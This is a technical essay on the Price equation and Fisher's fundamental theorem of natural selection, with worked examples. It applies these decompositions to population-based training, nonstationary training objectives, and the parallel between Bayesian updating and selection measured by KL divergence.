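Iacovacci proposes treating evolution as causal inference. When an asexual organism has a mutant offspring, the two differ genetically only by the mutation. The parent can therefore serve as the control in a natural experiment, and the offspring as the treated subject. The difference between their fitnesses, measured over the same period, is the effect of the mutation. Averaging this difference over many pairs with the same parental type and the same mutation gives an average mutation effect.

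For each parental type, Iacovacci then adds up the average effects of all its possible mutations, each multiplied by the fraction of offspring that have it. The result, τ, is the amount by which mutation changes the average fitness of that type's offspring. In his notation, w is unscaled fitness, such as a count of offspring, and w̄ is its average. The change in average fitness over one generation is

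Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E(wτ)/w̄

This is the Price equation with fitness as the trait. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so the first part is the selection term. The second part is the transmission term, which Iacovacci interprets as the causal effect of mutations.

In the running example, offspring numbers of one and three give an average of 2 and a variance of 1, so the first part is 0.5. Without mutation, average fitness would rise from 2 to 2.5. If one fifth of the second type's offspring mutate into the first type, each mutation lowers fitness by 2, so τ is −0.4 for the second type and zero for the first. The second part is then 0.5 × 3 × (−0.4) / 2 = −0.3, and average fitness rises only to 2.2. When the second type's share reaches 0.7, the two parts are 0.35 and −0.35, so average fitness stops changing.

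If all types mutate at the same rate, Iacovacci further divides the mutation part into a term that reflects the average effect of a mutation and a covariance that is positive when fitter types have better mutations available to them.

He also connects the equation to the error threshold, the mutation rate above which selection cannot keep the fittest type in the population. He describes the threshold as the point where the loss from mutation exactly cancels the gain from selection. But the two cancel at every equilibrium, so cancellation alone does not locate the threshold. In the example, they cancel at a mutation rate of one fifth, although the second type would survive at any rate below two thirds.

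The causal reading depends on strong assumptions. Iacovacci assumes that haploid organisms, which have a single set of chromosomes, reproduce asexually in a static environment where each type's fitness stays constant. Mutations must not affect the fitness of other individuals or be more likely to occur when they would help. If the environment changed between generations, the transmission term would also include the effect of that change on fitness. Iacovacci shows that the formula still holds approximately if fitness depends slightly on the mix of types and mutations are rare. His exact result applies to an infinite population, which has no chance fluctuations.

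Together, these assumptions rule out poor food, good soil and biased inheritance, which leaves mutation as the only reason for offspring to differ in fitness from their parents. A biologist who grows asexual microbes under constant conditions may come close to meeting these assumptions, and could estimate the mutation part by comparing matched parents and offspring. The word "inference" is harder to justify, because shares in the population change in line with the effects of mutations, but the biologist estimates those effects.

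### Sorting the changes in a set of training runs

The following steps assign a change to one term or the other.

1. Choose the property z and the two moments at which to record it.
2. For each later member, write down which earlier member it came from.
3. Recalculate the earlier average with the new shares and the old values. The difference this makes is the selection term.
4. Put the rest of the change in the transmission term, and list its causes separately if the records allow it.

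Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced population based training in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). It is a good test because it mixes selection with gradient descent. Several networks train at the same time with different hyperparameters, settings such as the step size that gradient descent does not adjust. From time to time, the program replaces a poorly performing network with a copy of a better one, including its parameters and hyperparameters. It then changes the copied hyperparameters at random, and training continues.

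Suppose there are four runs, and z is a run's score on a fixed test. We record z just before the program replaces run A with a copy of run D, and again after all the runs have trained further.

| Earlier run | Score before | Later runs descended from it | Relative fitness | Scores after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| B | 60 | 1 | 1 | 64 | 4 |
| C | 70 | 1 | 1 | 73 | 3 |
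| D | 80 | 2 | 2 | 81 and 84 | 2.5 |

The average score rises from 65 to 75.5. Copying alone, with each score unchanged, would have raised it to (60 + 70 + 80 + 80) / 4 = 72.5, so the selection term is 7.5. The transmission term is the remaining 3 points, which come from gradient descent after the copying.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. To measure selection among networks, the links have to follow the copied parameters. If each run has its own computer and the links follow the computers instead, run A's computer goes from 50 to 84, every computer has exactly one ancestor and one descendant, and all 10.5 points fall in the transmission term. This describes the computers correctly but hides the copying.

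Which causes belong to each term also depends on z. If z is the step size, gradient descent contributes nothing, because it doesn't change the step size. Replacing A's step size with a copy of D's belongs to selection, and the random change to the copy belongs to transmission, like a mutation. Jaderberg and colleagues also allow the program to draw a new step size from the original range. The run still descends from D through its parameters, so this change also belongs to transmission. A new network with random parameters would have no ancestor, so the equation would need the extra term that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith derived.

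The timing of the records also matters. In population-based training, the runs do not all stop for replacement at the same time, so there are no separate generations. Between two records, a run might improve by 10 points before a copy of another run replaces it. Its improvement then gets zero weight in the transmission term, like the altered traits of Frank's sick individuals. Tracing descent correctly requires a log of every copy.

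*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to language models, in populations of 8 and 16. It counts each replacement as a selection event and counts mutation events separately. The best test accuracy was 80.96% in the larger population and 79.36% in the smaller one, but each figure is the score of a single member, and the Price equation describes averages. The event counts don't measure how much replacement changed the average. In a population of 16, replacing a run that scores 79 with a copy of one that scores 80 adds only a sixteenth of a point to the selection term. In the example with four runs, a single replacement added 7.5 points.

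## Separating learning from a changing environment

Iacovacci had to assume a static environment because average fitness can also change when the environment does. Similarly, a network's loss can go up because its parameters got worse or because its task got harder, and the loss curve alone doesn't show which. In 1930, the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher separated the change in fitness due to natural selection from the change due to the environment, in a result he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection.

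### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Fisher started by predicting each individual's fitness from its genes. Each gene gets a number, its average effect. An individual's predicted fitness is a baseline plus the average effects of the genes it carries, and the baseline and effects are those that fit the whole population best. Let p be the list of gene frequencies and b the list of average effects. If we put a 1 at the front of p, the baseline can be the first entry of b. The prediction errors average zero, so average fitness w̄ is b·p, and its change is

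Δw̄ = b·Δp + p′·Δb

The derivation is the same as for the Price equation, with new frequencies and old effects as the intermediate state. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) derives both equations from the rule for the change in a product.

In the running example, the two types leave one and three offspring. If a single gene makes the difference, the baseline is 1 and the gene's average effect is 2. Its frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the first part is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If a cold winter then reduces every individual's offspring by 0.4, the baseline falls to 0.6 and the second part is −0.4, so average fitness rises only from 2 to 2.1.

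Fisher's theorem is about the first part only. It equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the variance of the predicted fitnesses, divided by average fitness. With only one gene involved, this is the selection term in Iacovacci's formula, which also came to 0.5. (The division disappears if time is continuous or if fitness is scaled to average 1.)

Average fitness can fall even though the variance in fitness cannot be negative. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives a version of the theorem for discrete generations and notes that average fitness is certain to rise only if mutation rates are very low. The guarantee also requires each type's fitness to stay the same.

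Fisher attributed the whole second part to the environment, a term he used very broadly. Suppose asexual organisms can carry two genes, A and B. An organism with both leaves three offspring, and every other organism leaves one. The four possible combinations start out equally common. Average fitness is 1.5, each gene has an average effect of 1, and the baseline is 0.5. After one generation, the frequency of each gene has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, so the first part is 1/6 + 1/6, or about 0.33. Average fitness has risen by 0.5, from 1.5 to 2, so the second part is the remaining 0.17.

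The missing 0.17 is in the second part, even though the weather, the food and the number of offspring for each combination are unchanged. Organisms with A now carry B more often, so the average effect of each gene has risen from 1 to 1.2, while the baseline has fallen to 0.4. Fisher treated the other genes in the population as part of each gene's environment.

### Forty years of misreading

Most readers took Fisher to mean that a population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. The geneticist Sewall Wright, for example, pictured populations as climbing hills of average fitness and cited the theorem in support. On that reading the theorem is false in general. *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Frank and Slatkin, 1992) cites Moran's 1964 result that average fitness can fall when selection acts on two linked genes that interact. Commentators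 therefore concluded that the theorem held only under special conditions, although Fisher had called it exact.

Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that Fisher had meant only the part of the change in fitness due to natural selection. Read this way, the theorem is correct and as general as Fisher claimed. Price's clearest evidence is a sentence just before the theorem, in which Fisher attributes the increase in fitness to "all changes in gene ratio". Fisher had no symbol for a partial change, so he described it in words and often left out the ones that limited it to selection. Price also found many slips. For example, the 1958 edition of Fisher's book seems to print an old version of one derivation followed by its replacement.

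Ewens (1989), in *An interpretation and proof of the fundamental theorem of natural selection*, likewise found the theorem mathematically correct but thought it had less biological value than Fisher had claimed. Price was disappointed too. He wanted a theorem about fitness measured by a fixed standard. On his reading, selection always improves a species' fitness for the conditions of an instant earlier. Those conditions keep changing, so the improvements need not add up to progress by any fixed standard, and average fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise.

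Fisher had a reason to care about the first part alone. Frank (2011) explains in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* that no species can keep growing without overrunning the world or keep shrinking without dying out, so average growth rates stay close to zero. If selection is always pushing fitness up, something must be pushing it down by about the same amount. Fisher called this the deterioration of the environment, and he thought much of it came from competitors that were also improving.

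### Improvement that cancels out

Frank and Slatkin illustrate the deterioration with clutch size in birds. In many species, clutch size varies genetically and birds with larger clutches seem to have higher fitness, yet average clutch size does not appear to be increasing. In a model by Cooke and colleagues, a bird's clutch size depends on its territory size, which depends on how aggressive the bird is compared with the average.

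Suppose half the birds in a population have an aggressiveness of 1 and half have 3, and each bird lays 4 eggs times the ratio of its aggressiveness to the population average. The two types lay 2 and 6 eggs, for an average of 4. If the number of descendants is proportional to clutch size, the two types make up 0.25 and 0.75 of the next generation. If clutch size still depended on the old average aggressiveness of 2, the average clutch would now be 5 eggs. But average aggressiveness has risen to 2.5, so the two types lay 1.6 and 4.8 eggs, and the average is 4 again. Selection raises the average clutch by 1 egg, and the more competitive environment lowers it by 1.

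Cancellation is informative only if fitness is an actual count. Relative fitness averages 1 in every generation by definition, so the two parts of the change in its average always cancel. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) states as a general theorem that, for relative fitness, the environmental-change term is minus the variance. In the running example, the relative fitnesses go from 0.5 and 1.5 to 0.4 and 1.2, and the parts are +0.25 and −0.25 whether or not the environment changed.

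When two species interact, selection in one can change the environment of the other. Lively and Wade (2022), in *Host–parasite coevolution*, write a Price equation for each species, in a model where a parasite does best in a host of the matching type. Suppose that three quarters of the hosts are type 1 and one quarter type 2, that parasites are evenly split, and that parasites in the wrong host die. Type 1 parasites then have three times the fitness of type 2, and their share rises to 0.75. The chance that a parasite matches its host rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If infection reduces a host's fitness by 40%, average host fitness drops from 0.80 to 0.75. Both host types were infected equally often at first, so their shares did not change, and the whole drop appears in the environmental-change term of the hosts' equation.

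Lively and Wade also ran the model for 200 generations with four types on each side. Average fitness went up and down because the damage from the other species' evolution sometimes exceeded the gain from selection. When they made the two species benefit each other, the environmental-change term was positive. *Maternal-Offspring Interactions* includes a model in which the environment is purely physical and does not change. The environmental-change term is therefore absent, and average fitness rises by exactly the amount in Fisher's theorem.

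### Changes that selection itself causes

The birds' environment got worse only because selection had made the birds more aggressive, so it seems odd to attribute the gain to selection and the loss to the environment, especially when the loss is larger than the gain. *The purpose of adaptation* describes a population in which selfish individuals do better than others but make life worse for everyone. Suppose the type that leaves three offspring is selfish, and each rise of 0.25 in its share reduces every individual's offspring by one. After one generation, the selfish type leaves two offspring and the other type leaves none, and average fitness has fallen from 2 to 1.5. Fisher's split gives +0.5 for selection and −1 for the environment, although nothing would have changed without selection.

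Ewens and Lessard (2015), in *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, are unhappy with describing the first part as the change due to either gene frequencies or natural selection. They also doubt that the theorem has much long-term relevance. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* reports that mathematical population geneticists generally agree with Price that the theorem is true but that nobody has shown why it matters biologically.

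Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defends Fisher's split. He thinks a measure of natural selection should use only present conditions, even if selection is about to change them, because selection works without foresight. He would also exclude changes in how genes are combined. When plants fertilize themselves, half the offspring of those with two different copies of a gene have two identical copies. Suppose the mixed plants are 10 cm tall and make up half the population, and the rest are 12 cm tall. After one generation the mixed plants make up a quarter, so average height rises from 11 to 11.5 cm, although all plants had the same number of offspring and neither copy became more common. Grafen argues that an effect that occurs without selection should not count as selection when the trait is fitness.

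Frank replied in 2026 that the split reflects a choice of counterfactual. The algebra alone implies nothing about causes, and a causal reading requires choosing what to hold fixed. Fisher's choice gives the change in average fitness that would have occurred if gene frequencies had changed as they did but average effects had not. Frank does not expect the two sides to agree, and recommends understanding both.

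This makes Fisher's split legitimate, but not always useful. Predicting how many offspring the selfish population will leave next year requires the total change of −0.5 and knowledge of how fitness depends on the mix of types. Fisher's first part is the right quantity for measuring how strongly selection is acting now.

### A loss that does not move

In training, the environment is whatever determines the loss or reward besides the parameters. It may be a stream of data, an opponent in a game, or a reward model (a second network that scores the first one's outputs). Any of these can change during a run. When one does, the objective is nonstationary, and a flat loss curve does not mean that learning has stopped.

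Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and the loss L = (θ − c)², where c is the target. At first θ is 0 and c is 1, so the loss is 1. A gradient step with a step size of 0.25 moves θ to 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.25. Then the target moves to 1.5, and the loss goes back to 1. Anyone who records the loss once per round sees 1 both times, although the step lowered it by 0.75 and the new target raised it by 0.75.

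The full set of possible losses has four entries:

| | Target at 1 | Target at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The run went from the top left to the bottom right through the bottom left, because θ moved first. If the target had moved first, the loss would have risen by 1.25, from 1 to 2.25, and the step to θ = 0.5 would then have lowered it by 1.25. The total change is zero on both routes, but the reduction attributed to learning is 0.75 when θ moves first and 1.25 when the target moves first.

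The difference of 0.5 arises because moving θ toward the target lowers the loss more when the target is farther away. In general this joint effect of the two movements is −2ΔθΔc, and the order in which the movements are counted determines which part includes it. Fisher's split puts it in the environmental part, as do Lively and Wade, who found it small in their simulations. Averaging the results from the two orders gives −1 for learning and +1 for the target, which treats both changes alike but corresponds to neither order.

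Economists have the same difficulty with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which Frank shows has the same form as Fisher's split. It divides the difference in average pay between two groups into a part due to differences in characteristics such as education and a part due to differences in how much those characteristics add to pay. Suppose one group averages 12 years of education and earns $2 an hour for each year of education, while another averages 10 years and earns $1.50 for each. The second group earns $9 an hour less. Education accounts for $4 of that gap at the first group's rates and $3 at the second group's. Economists have debated the choice of reference group for decades, partly because the rest of the gap may reflect discrimination.

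Smaller steps make the order matter less. Suppose θ and c cover the same distances in ten rounds, each moving 0.05 per round. The learning part then totals −0.975 if θ moves first in each round and −1.025 if c does. Scoring a run frequently therefore removes most of the ambiguity if the objective changes gradually. It does not help when someone replaces the whole dataset or reward model at once.

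The choice between the two orders can even determine whether a step counts as an improvement. Suppose the target jumps to −1 instead of 1.5. Measured against the old target, the step from 0 to 0.5 lowered the loss by 0.75. Measured against the new one, it raised the loss by 1.25, from 1 to 2.25. The first figure is the better test of the training rule, because the rule used only the old target. The second matters more when choosing which version of the network to use from now on.

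### Reporting both parts from a training run

Fisher's environmental part is usually hard to measure in nature, because nobody can put this year's animals back into last year's conditions. Engineers can often easily run current software under earlier conditions, if they saved what they need to recreate those conditions.

1. At each time of interest, save the parameters and a frozen copy of whatever defined the score.
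2. Score the old and new parameters on both the old and the new version, using the same examples and random seeds where possible.
3. Report all four scores, or the learning part by each version along with the total change.
4. State which version the training was using when it made the update.

The source of the environmental change determines what to hold fixed when measuring learning. For a data stream, a held-out sample from each period is enough. In reinforcement learning, the system's own actions affect which situations it meets, so a better system may face harder situations and score no higher. Scoring the old and new systems from the same saved starting situations separates the effect of learning from the effect of the changed situations.

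When the environment consists of opponents, the frozen copies are earlier versions of the players. A program that trains by playing a symmetric game against its latest version wins about half its games however much it improves. If the new version beats the old one 70% of the time, learning adds 20 percentage points to the win rate and the stronger opponent subtracts 20. The contributions are the same if the opponent changes first. The old version would win 30% of its games against the new one, a drop of 20 points, and then updating the player would bring the rate back to 50%.

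Reward models need more care because their scores often have no meaningful zero. If a new reward model gives every output 3 points more than the old one, average reward rises by 3 even though the network has learned nothing. The extra 3 points go into the environmental part in either order, so they don't change the learning part. A new model that doubles every score is a bigger problem because the learning part measured with it also doubles. The learning parts measured with the old and new models are then comparable only after rescaling.

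With several networks, the change in average score can come from selection as well as from learning and a changing environment. In the population-based training example, copying raised the average score by 7.5 points and further training raised it by 3, all on one fixed test. Suppose the engineers switch to a harder test at the end, and the final networks average 70.5 on it, compared with 75.5 on the original test. The reported average then rises by only 5.5 points. If z is the reported score, the Price equation gives a selection term of 7.5 and a transmission term of −2, which is negative even though training helped. Scoring the final networks on both tests splits the −2 into +3 from training and −5 from the harder test.

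None of these comparisons shows why the objective changed. If c always moved to stay 1 ahead of θ, every step would lower the loss when it was taken, but the loss at the end of each round would still be 1. As in the selfish population, an update can succeed under the current objective and also cause the change that cancels its gain.

The learning parts of successive rounds also do not add up to overall progress. Suppose the target alternates between 1 and −1, and each step takes θ halfway to the current target. θ soon settles into alternating between −1/3 and 1/3. Every step then lowers the current loss by 1.33, so the sum of the learning parts grows without limit while θ keeps returning to the same two values. Scoring every checkpoint on a fixed test would reveal the cycle. It would also supply the kind of fixed standard that Price found missing from Fisher's theorem, though only for the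 abilities the test measures.

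## Writing Bayesian updating as selection and measuring the information gained

Statisticians can measure how much an observation changes someone's beliefs, in units that do not depend on what the beliefs are about. The same measures apply to populations because Bayes's rule and selection with perfect inheritance use the same arithmetic, as the coin example showed. Frank and others have concluded that selection accumulates information about the environment. It is easy to calculate how much information accumulates, but harder to say what it is about.

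### The correspondence and its direction

Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed the match between Bayesian updating and selection. Both use unscaled fitness, so average fitness corresponds to the overall probability of the data.

| Selection | Bayesian updating | Two types | Two coins |
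|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | Prior | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Fitness | Likelihood | 1, 3 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| Average fitness | Probability of the data | 2 | 0.4 |
| Share after | Posterior | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75 |

The fitnesses are five times the likelihoods, which doesn't affect the shares but does affect the averages. An average fitness of 2 means that the population doubles, whereas the average likelihood of 0.4 is the overall probability of heads under the two hypotheses.

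When hypotheses are grouped into models, the probability of the data under each model acts as a kind of fitness for that model. Suppose one model contains the 20% and 60% coins, equally probable, and another contains only an 80% coin. If the models start out equally probable and the coin lands heads, their likelihoods are 0.4 and 0.8, so their probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3. Within the first model, the coins' probabilities again move to 0.25 and 0.75. This is Price's selection between and within groups, with each model as a group and its likelihood as the group's average fitness. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* builds on this parallel.

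Shalizi claims that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, not that everything that follows the replicator equation is Bayesian updating. He calls Bayesian updating an extra simple case because the likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on how probable anyone thinks it is. Fitness often does depend on each type's share of the population. For example, if there are two types, each individual might leave a number of offspring equal to four times the other type's share. At shares of 0.25 and 0.75, each individual of the rare type then leaves three offspring and each of the common type leaves one, so the shares become equal. If hypotheses behaved like this, evidence would favor whichever one fewer people believed.

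Harper also describes Bayesian inference as a special case, but he treats the replicator equation itself as a process of inference. He measures its progress by the KL divergence of a stable mix of types from the current mix, and calls this divergence potential information. In the example with the rare type, potential information falls from 0.144 to zero. But the stable mix is only the one that resists invasion by other mixes, and reaching it doesn't make any hypothesis about the world more probable.

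The reversed reading is still in use. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) describes the replicator equation as a Bayesian filter, a method that updates beliefs as data arrive. It credits this view to Shalizi, although he described Bayesian updating as a replicator equation.

### Types as forecasts

In some populations, fitness really is a likelihood. Suppose there are two types of desert plant, and each plant makes five seeds, some that survive only in wet years and others that survive only in dry years. The first type makes one wet-year seed and four dry-year seeds, and the second makes three and two. They leave one and three offspring in a wet year, as in the running example, and four and two in a dry year. Dividing these numbers by five gives the two coins' probabilities of heads and tails. Each type's mix of seeds works as a weather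 forecast, and its fitness is proportional to the probability that the forecast assigned to the weather that occurred.

Shalizi compares Bayesian updating to selection in a fluctuating environment. In the plant example, a wet year moves the shares from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75), and a dry year then moves them to (0.4, 0.6). A head followed by a tail would change the probabilities of the two coins in the same way.

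In *Redefining Fitness*, Bettencourt and colleagues (2025) propose defining fitness in general as a likelihood. They want to avoid the circularity of defining it as relative reproductive success, which makes "the fittest leave the most offspring" true by definition. A likelihood instead bases fitness on a probability model of how a type's characteristics relate to its environment. This removes the circularity for the desert plants, because anyone can count the two kinds of seed before the weather is known.

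Reading offspring numbers as probabilities is less natural for types that do not trade success in one environment against success in another. Suppose a third type of plant leaves four offspring in wet years and four in dry years, and so wins because it is hardier rather than because it predicts the weather better. Divided by five, its "probabilities" are 0.8 and 0.8, which add up to 1.6. We could instead divide all the offspring numbers by ten, which brings every total to 1 or less, and assign the rest to a third kind of year. But the first and second types would then each give half their probability to a kind of year that never comes.

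### Measuring a single step

KL divergence gives the usual measure of what someone gains by moving from a prior to a posterior. For new shares q′ and old shares q, it is

D(q′‖q) = Σ q′ᵢ ln(q′ᵢ/qᵢ)

The natural logarithm, ln, gives the divergence in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. In the running example, the divergence is 0.25 × ln 0.5 + 0.75 × ln 1.5 = 0.131 nats, or 0.189 bits.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, explains the measure in terms of codes that record the type of each member of a large population as a string of 0s and 1s. When two types are equally common, the best code uses one bit per member. When their shares change to 0.25 and 0.75, a code that gives shorter strings to more common sequences uses 0.811 bits per member. Using the old code for the new population therefore wastes 0.189 bits per member.

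KL divergence depends on the direction. The divergence of the old shares from the new ones is

D(q‖q′) = 0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln(2/3) = 0.144

Frank obtains the sum of the two divergences from the Price equation by using the logarithm of fitness as the trait. He prefers logarithms because fitness is a ratio of shares, and ratios multiply from one generation to the next while their logarithms add. With z = ln w, the selection term is

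Σ Δqᵢ ln wᵢ = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ) ln(q′ᵢ/qᵢ) = D(q′‖q) + D(q‖q′)

This sum is the Jeffreys divergence, J. In the example, the values of ln w are −0.693 and 0.405, so the selection term is 0.25 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 0.405 = 0.275. This equals the sum of the two divergences, 0.131 + 0.144. Each divergence is the absolute value of an average of ln w, which is −0.144 over the old shares and +0.131 over the new ones.

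Frank calls J the information that a population accumulates by selection. Bayesians usually report D(q′‖q), and *The Mathematics of Evolution* also uses a KL divergence, under the name selective entropy. In the running example, J is 0.275 nats and D(q′‖q) is 0.131 nats, so "the information gained" depends on which measure an author uses. Frank also points out that J is the same in both directions, so if selection later returned the shares from (0.25, 0.75) to (0.5, 0.5), J would again be 0.275 nats.

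### From small steps to extinction

The variance in relative fitness, which Fisher's theorem uses, is 0.25 in the running example. Frank shows that J is this variance multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting line of log fitness against fitness. Log fitness rises by 1.099 as fitness rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so the slope is 1.099 and J is 1.099 × 0.25 = 0.275. When fitness differences are small, ln w is close to w − 1, so the slope is close to 1 and J is close to the variance. The following table shows this for two types that start with equal shares.

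| Relative fitnesses | Variance | D(q′‖q) | D(q‖q′) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.495 | 0.830 | 1.325 |
| 0.5, 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.131 | 0.144 | 0.275 |
| 0.9, 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.00501 | 0.00503 | 0.01003 |
| 0.99, 1.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

For small steps, each KL divergence is about half the variance, so the measures differ by little more than that factor of two. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Baez (2021) proves a continuous-time version, in which the variance in fitness determines how fast the shares change, as measured by the Fisher–Rao metric. His result allows fitness to depend on the sizes of all the populations.

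For large steps, J can be infinite while the other measures stay finite. If the first type leaves no offspring, the variance is 1 and D(q′‖q) is 0.693 nats, or one bit. But D(q‖q′), and therefore J, is infinite because the new shares give zero probability to a type that used to exist. The same happens when a single head refutes the hypothesis that a coin always lands tails. Such cases can be compared using D(q′‖q) but not J.

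The divergences of successive steps also don't add up to the divergence from first to last. If two types leave one and three offspring respectively in each of two generations, their shares go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75) and then to (0.1, 0.9). The KL divergences of the two steps are 0.131 and 0.072 nats, which add up to 0.203, but the final shares diverge from the original ones by 0.368. Likewise, a statistician who sees two heads would report a gain of 0.203 nats if she added up the gains from each flip and 0.368 if she treated both flips as one observation, even though the data and the posterior are the same.

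### Approximate posteriors

To calculate a posterior exactly, a statistician needs the average likelihood over all the hypotheses. This is easy to compute with two coins, but a model with many parameters has too many possible settings to sum over. In variational Bayes, the statistician instead picks a convenient family of distributions, such as bell curves, and searches it for the member closest to the true posterior.

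She doesn't know the true posterior, so she can't measure the distance to it directly. Instead she maximizes a score called the evidence lower bound, which is the average log-likelihood under the approximate posterior q̂ minus the KL divergence of q̂ from the prior. The log of the probability of the data equals this score plus the KL divergence of q̂ from the true posterior. Since the probability of the data is fixed, every increase in the score reduces that divergence by the same amount.

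Frank writes the change in this score as a Price equation. Let L be the unscaled likelihood. The value of a hypothesis is ln L at the start and ln L − ln(q̂/q) at the end, so that the average value is the score both times. The equation then gives

Δz̄ = Σ (q̂ᵢ − qᵢ) ln Lᵢ − D(q̂‖q)

The selection term is the gain in average log-likelihood from moving probability toward hypotheses that fit the data. The transmission term is minus the KL divergence from the prior, which acts as a charge for moving. After one head, with both coins equally probable beforehand, different choices of q̂ give these results:

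| Probability given to the 60% coin | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.110 | −0.020 | 0.090 |
| 0.75 | 0.275 | −0.131 | 0.144 |
| 0.9 | 0.439 | −0.368 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.549 | −0.693 | −0.144 |

The score is highest at 0.75, the true posterior, where it rises from −1.060 to −0.916, which is ln 0.4, the log of the probability of heads. The selection term is still 0.275, because unscaled likelihoods differ from relative fitness only by a constant factor. Subtracting 0.131 leaves a gain of 0.144, which is D(q‖q′), the distance from the prior to the posterior. Becoming certain gives the largest selection term but a lower score than ignoring the flip.

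In the earlier coin example, the transmission term was zero because each hypothesis had a fixed label as its value. The hypotheses are also fixed here, but their values include the change in their own probability. Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, describes the second part of the equation as a change in the frame of reference, and the transmission term here is a clear example. It resembles Fisher's environmental part, which also includes losses that selection causes by changing the shares.

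The reason for maximizing the evidence lower bound comes from probability theory, not from the Price equation. Frank notes that we are free to choose the values, and he chose them so that their average would be this bound.

Changing the weight on the penalty for moving away from the prior changes which probabilities are best. *Bio-inspired feedback-circuit implementation of discrete, free energy optimizing, winner-take-all computations* uses a formula with an adjustable weight to describe both Bayesian inference and decisions with limited resources. Halving the penalty in the coin example has the same effect as squaring the likelihoods, so the best probability for the 60% coin becomes 0.9. Engineers use a similar penalty to keep a language model close to its starting version when they train it on rewards.

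The neuroscientist Karl Friston built a general theory of the brain on variational Bayes. He describes perception and action as minimizing free energy, a quantity that falls whenever the evidence lower bound rises. In his account, the selection term is a gain in accuracy and the KL divergence is a penalty for complexity. Frank thinks that Friston's analyses are all about giving higher probability to what happens without making the model needlessly complicated. He also thinks the Price equation shows this balance more plainly than the analogy with free energy does.

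### What the information is about

Frank stresses that KL divergence measures how efficiently a code describes the shares, whatever the types are, so the running example gives 0.131 nats for genes, seeds and coins alike. To know what the information is about, one has to say what distinguishes the types and why some did better. In the plant example, it is about recent weather. If the second type had left more offspring only because it grew on richer soil, the gain would still be 0.131 nats, but it would not show that any inherited trait was useful.

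The shares must also be counted by descent, with each descendant assigned to its ancestor's type. In an earlier example, mutation alone moved the type frequencies from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75). Counting descendants by their own types would give a divergence of 0.131 nats, although selection contributed nothing.

Chance also produces spurious gains. Suppose two equally fit types have equal shares in a population of 100, and each member of the next generation is the offspring of a randomly drawn parent. The new shares will usually differ slightly from the old ones, and D(q′‖q) averages about 0.005 nats per generation. This counts as information gained by selection if we calculate fitness from the number of offspring each type actually had, but the gain is zero if we use expected fitness.

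Iacovacci also objects that the Bayesian reading requires an infinite population and ignores the large part of molecular evolution that is not adaptive. In *Bayes and Darwin*, Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022) partly answer the objection about population size. They find that the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model of chance in finite populations, is equivalent to a particle filter, which approximates a belief with a limited number of sample points. The filter draws its next sample points at random in proportion to likelihood, just as the population draws its next generation in proportion to fitness. A finite population is therefore subject to the same kind of random error as an estimate from a small sample.

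Czégel and colleagues also suggest that the shares of types optimally encode regularities of a changing environment and so predict future environments. The arithmetic of one update is not enough to support this claim. When mutation is the prediction step, the claim depends on mutation rates matching the rates at which the environment changes, as in the example of the coin that someone secretly swaps.

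A population can also gain information through selection without keeping it. In the earlier example with mutation, the second type's share settles at 0.7. In each generation, selection raises the share to 0.875, a gain in J of 0.192 nats, and mutation then brings it back to 0.7. Frank gives the general condition that, at equilibrium, selection gains exactly as much information as other processes destroy. The gains add up to 19 nats after 100 generations, but the population is no better suited to its environment than it was at the start. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* avoids this problem by comparing the distribution that selection produces with the one that would exist by the same time without selection. At equilibrium, this measure stays constant instead of growing every generation.

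In 2012, Frank thought that the Bayesian analogy did little more than match labels and had not contributed significantly to understanding selection, though he left open whether someone could develop it further. *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* takes the derivation in his 2012 paper as a major step toward a Bayesian account of evolution, while noting that he prefers to interpret it through information theory. They agree on the mathematics but differ on how to interpret it. The Bayesian reading adds most where a type's characteristics amount to a forecast, as with the desert plants, because the likelihoods then come from something other than the number of offspring.

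Even then, a forecast's success does not show that it is true. Suppose the coin actually lands heads 40% of the time, so that both hypotheses are false. Each head triples the odds in favor of the 60% coin, and each tail halves them. Ten flips with four heads multiply the odds by 3⁴/2⁶, or about 1.27, and after 300 flips with the same proportion of heads, the odds exceed 1,000 to 1. Shalizi shows that, under his assumptions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions come closest to the data in KL divergence, whether or not any of them is correct.

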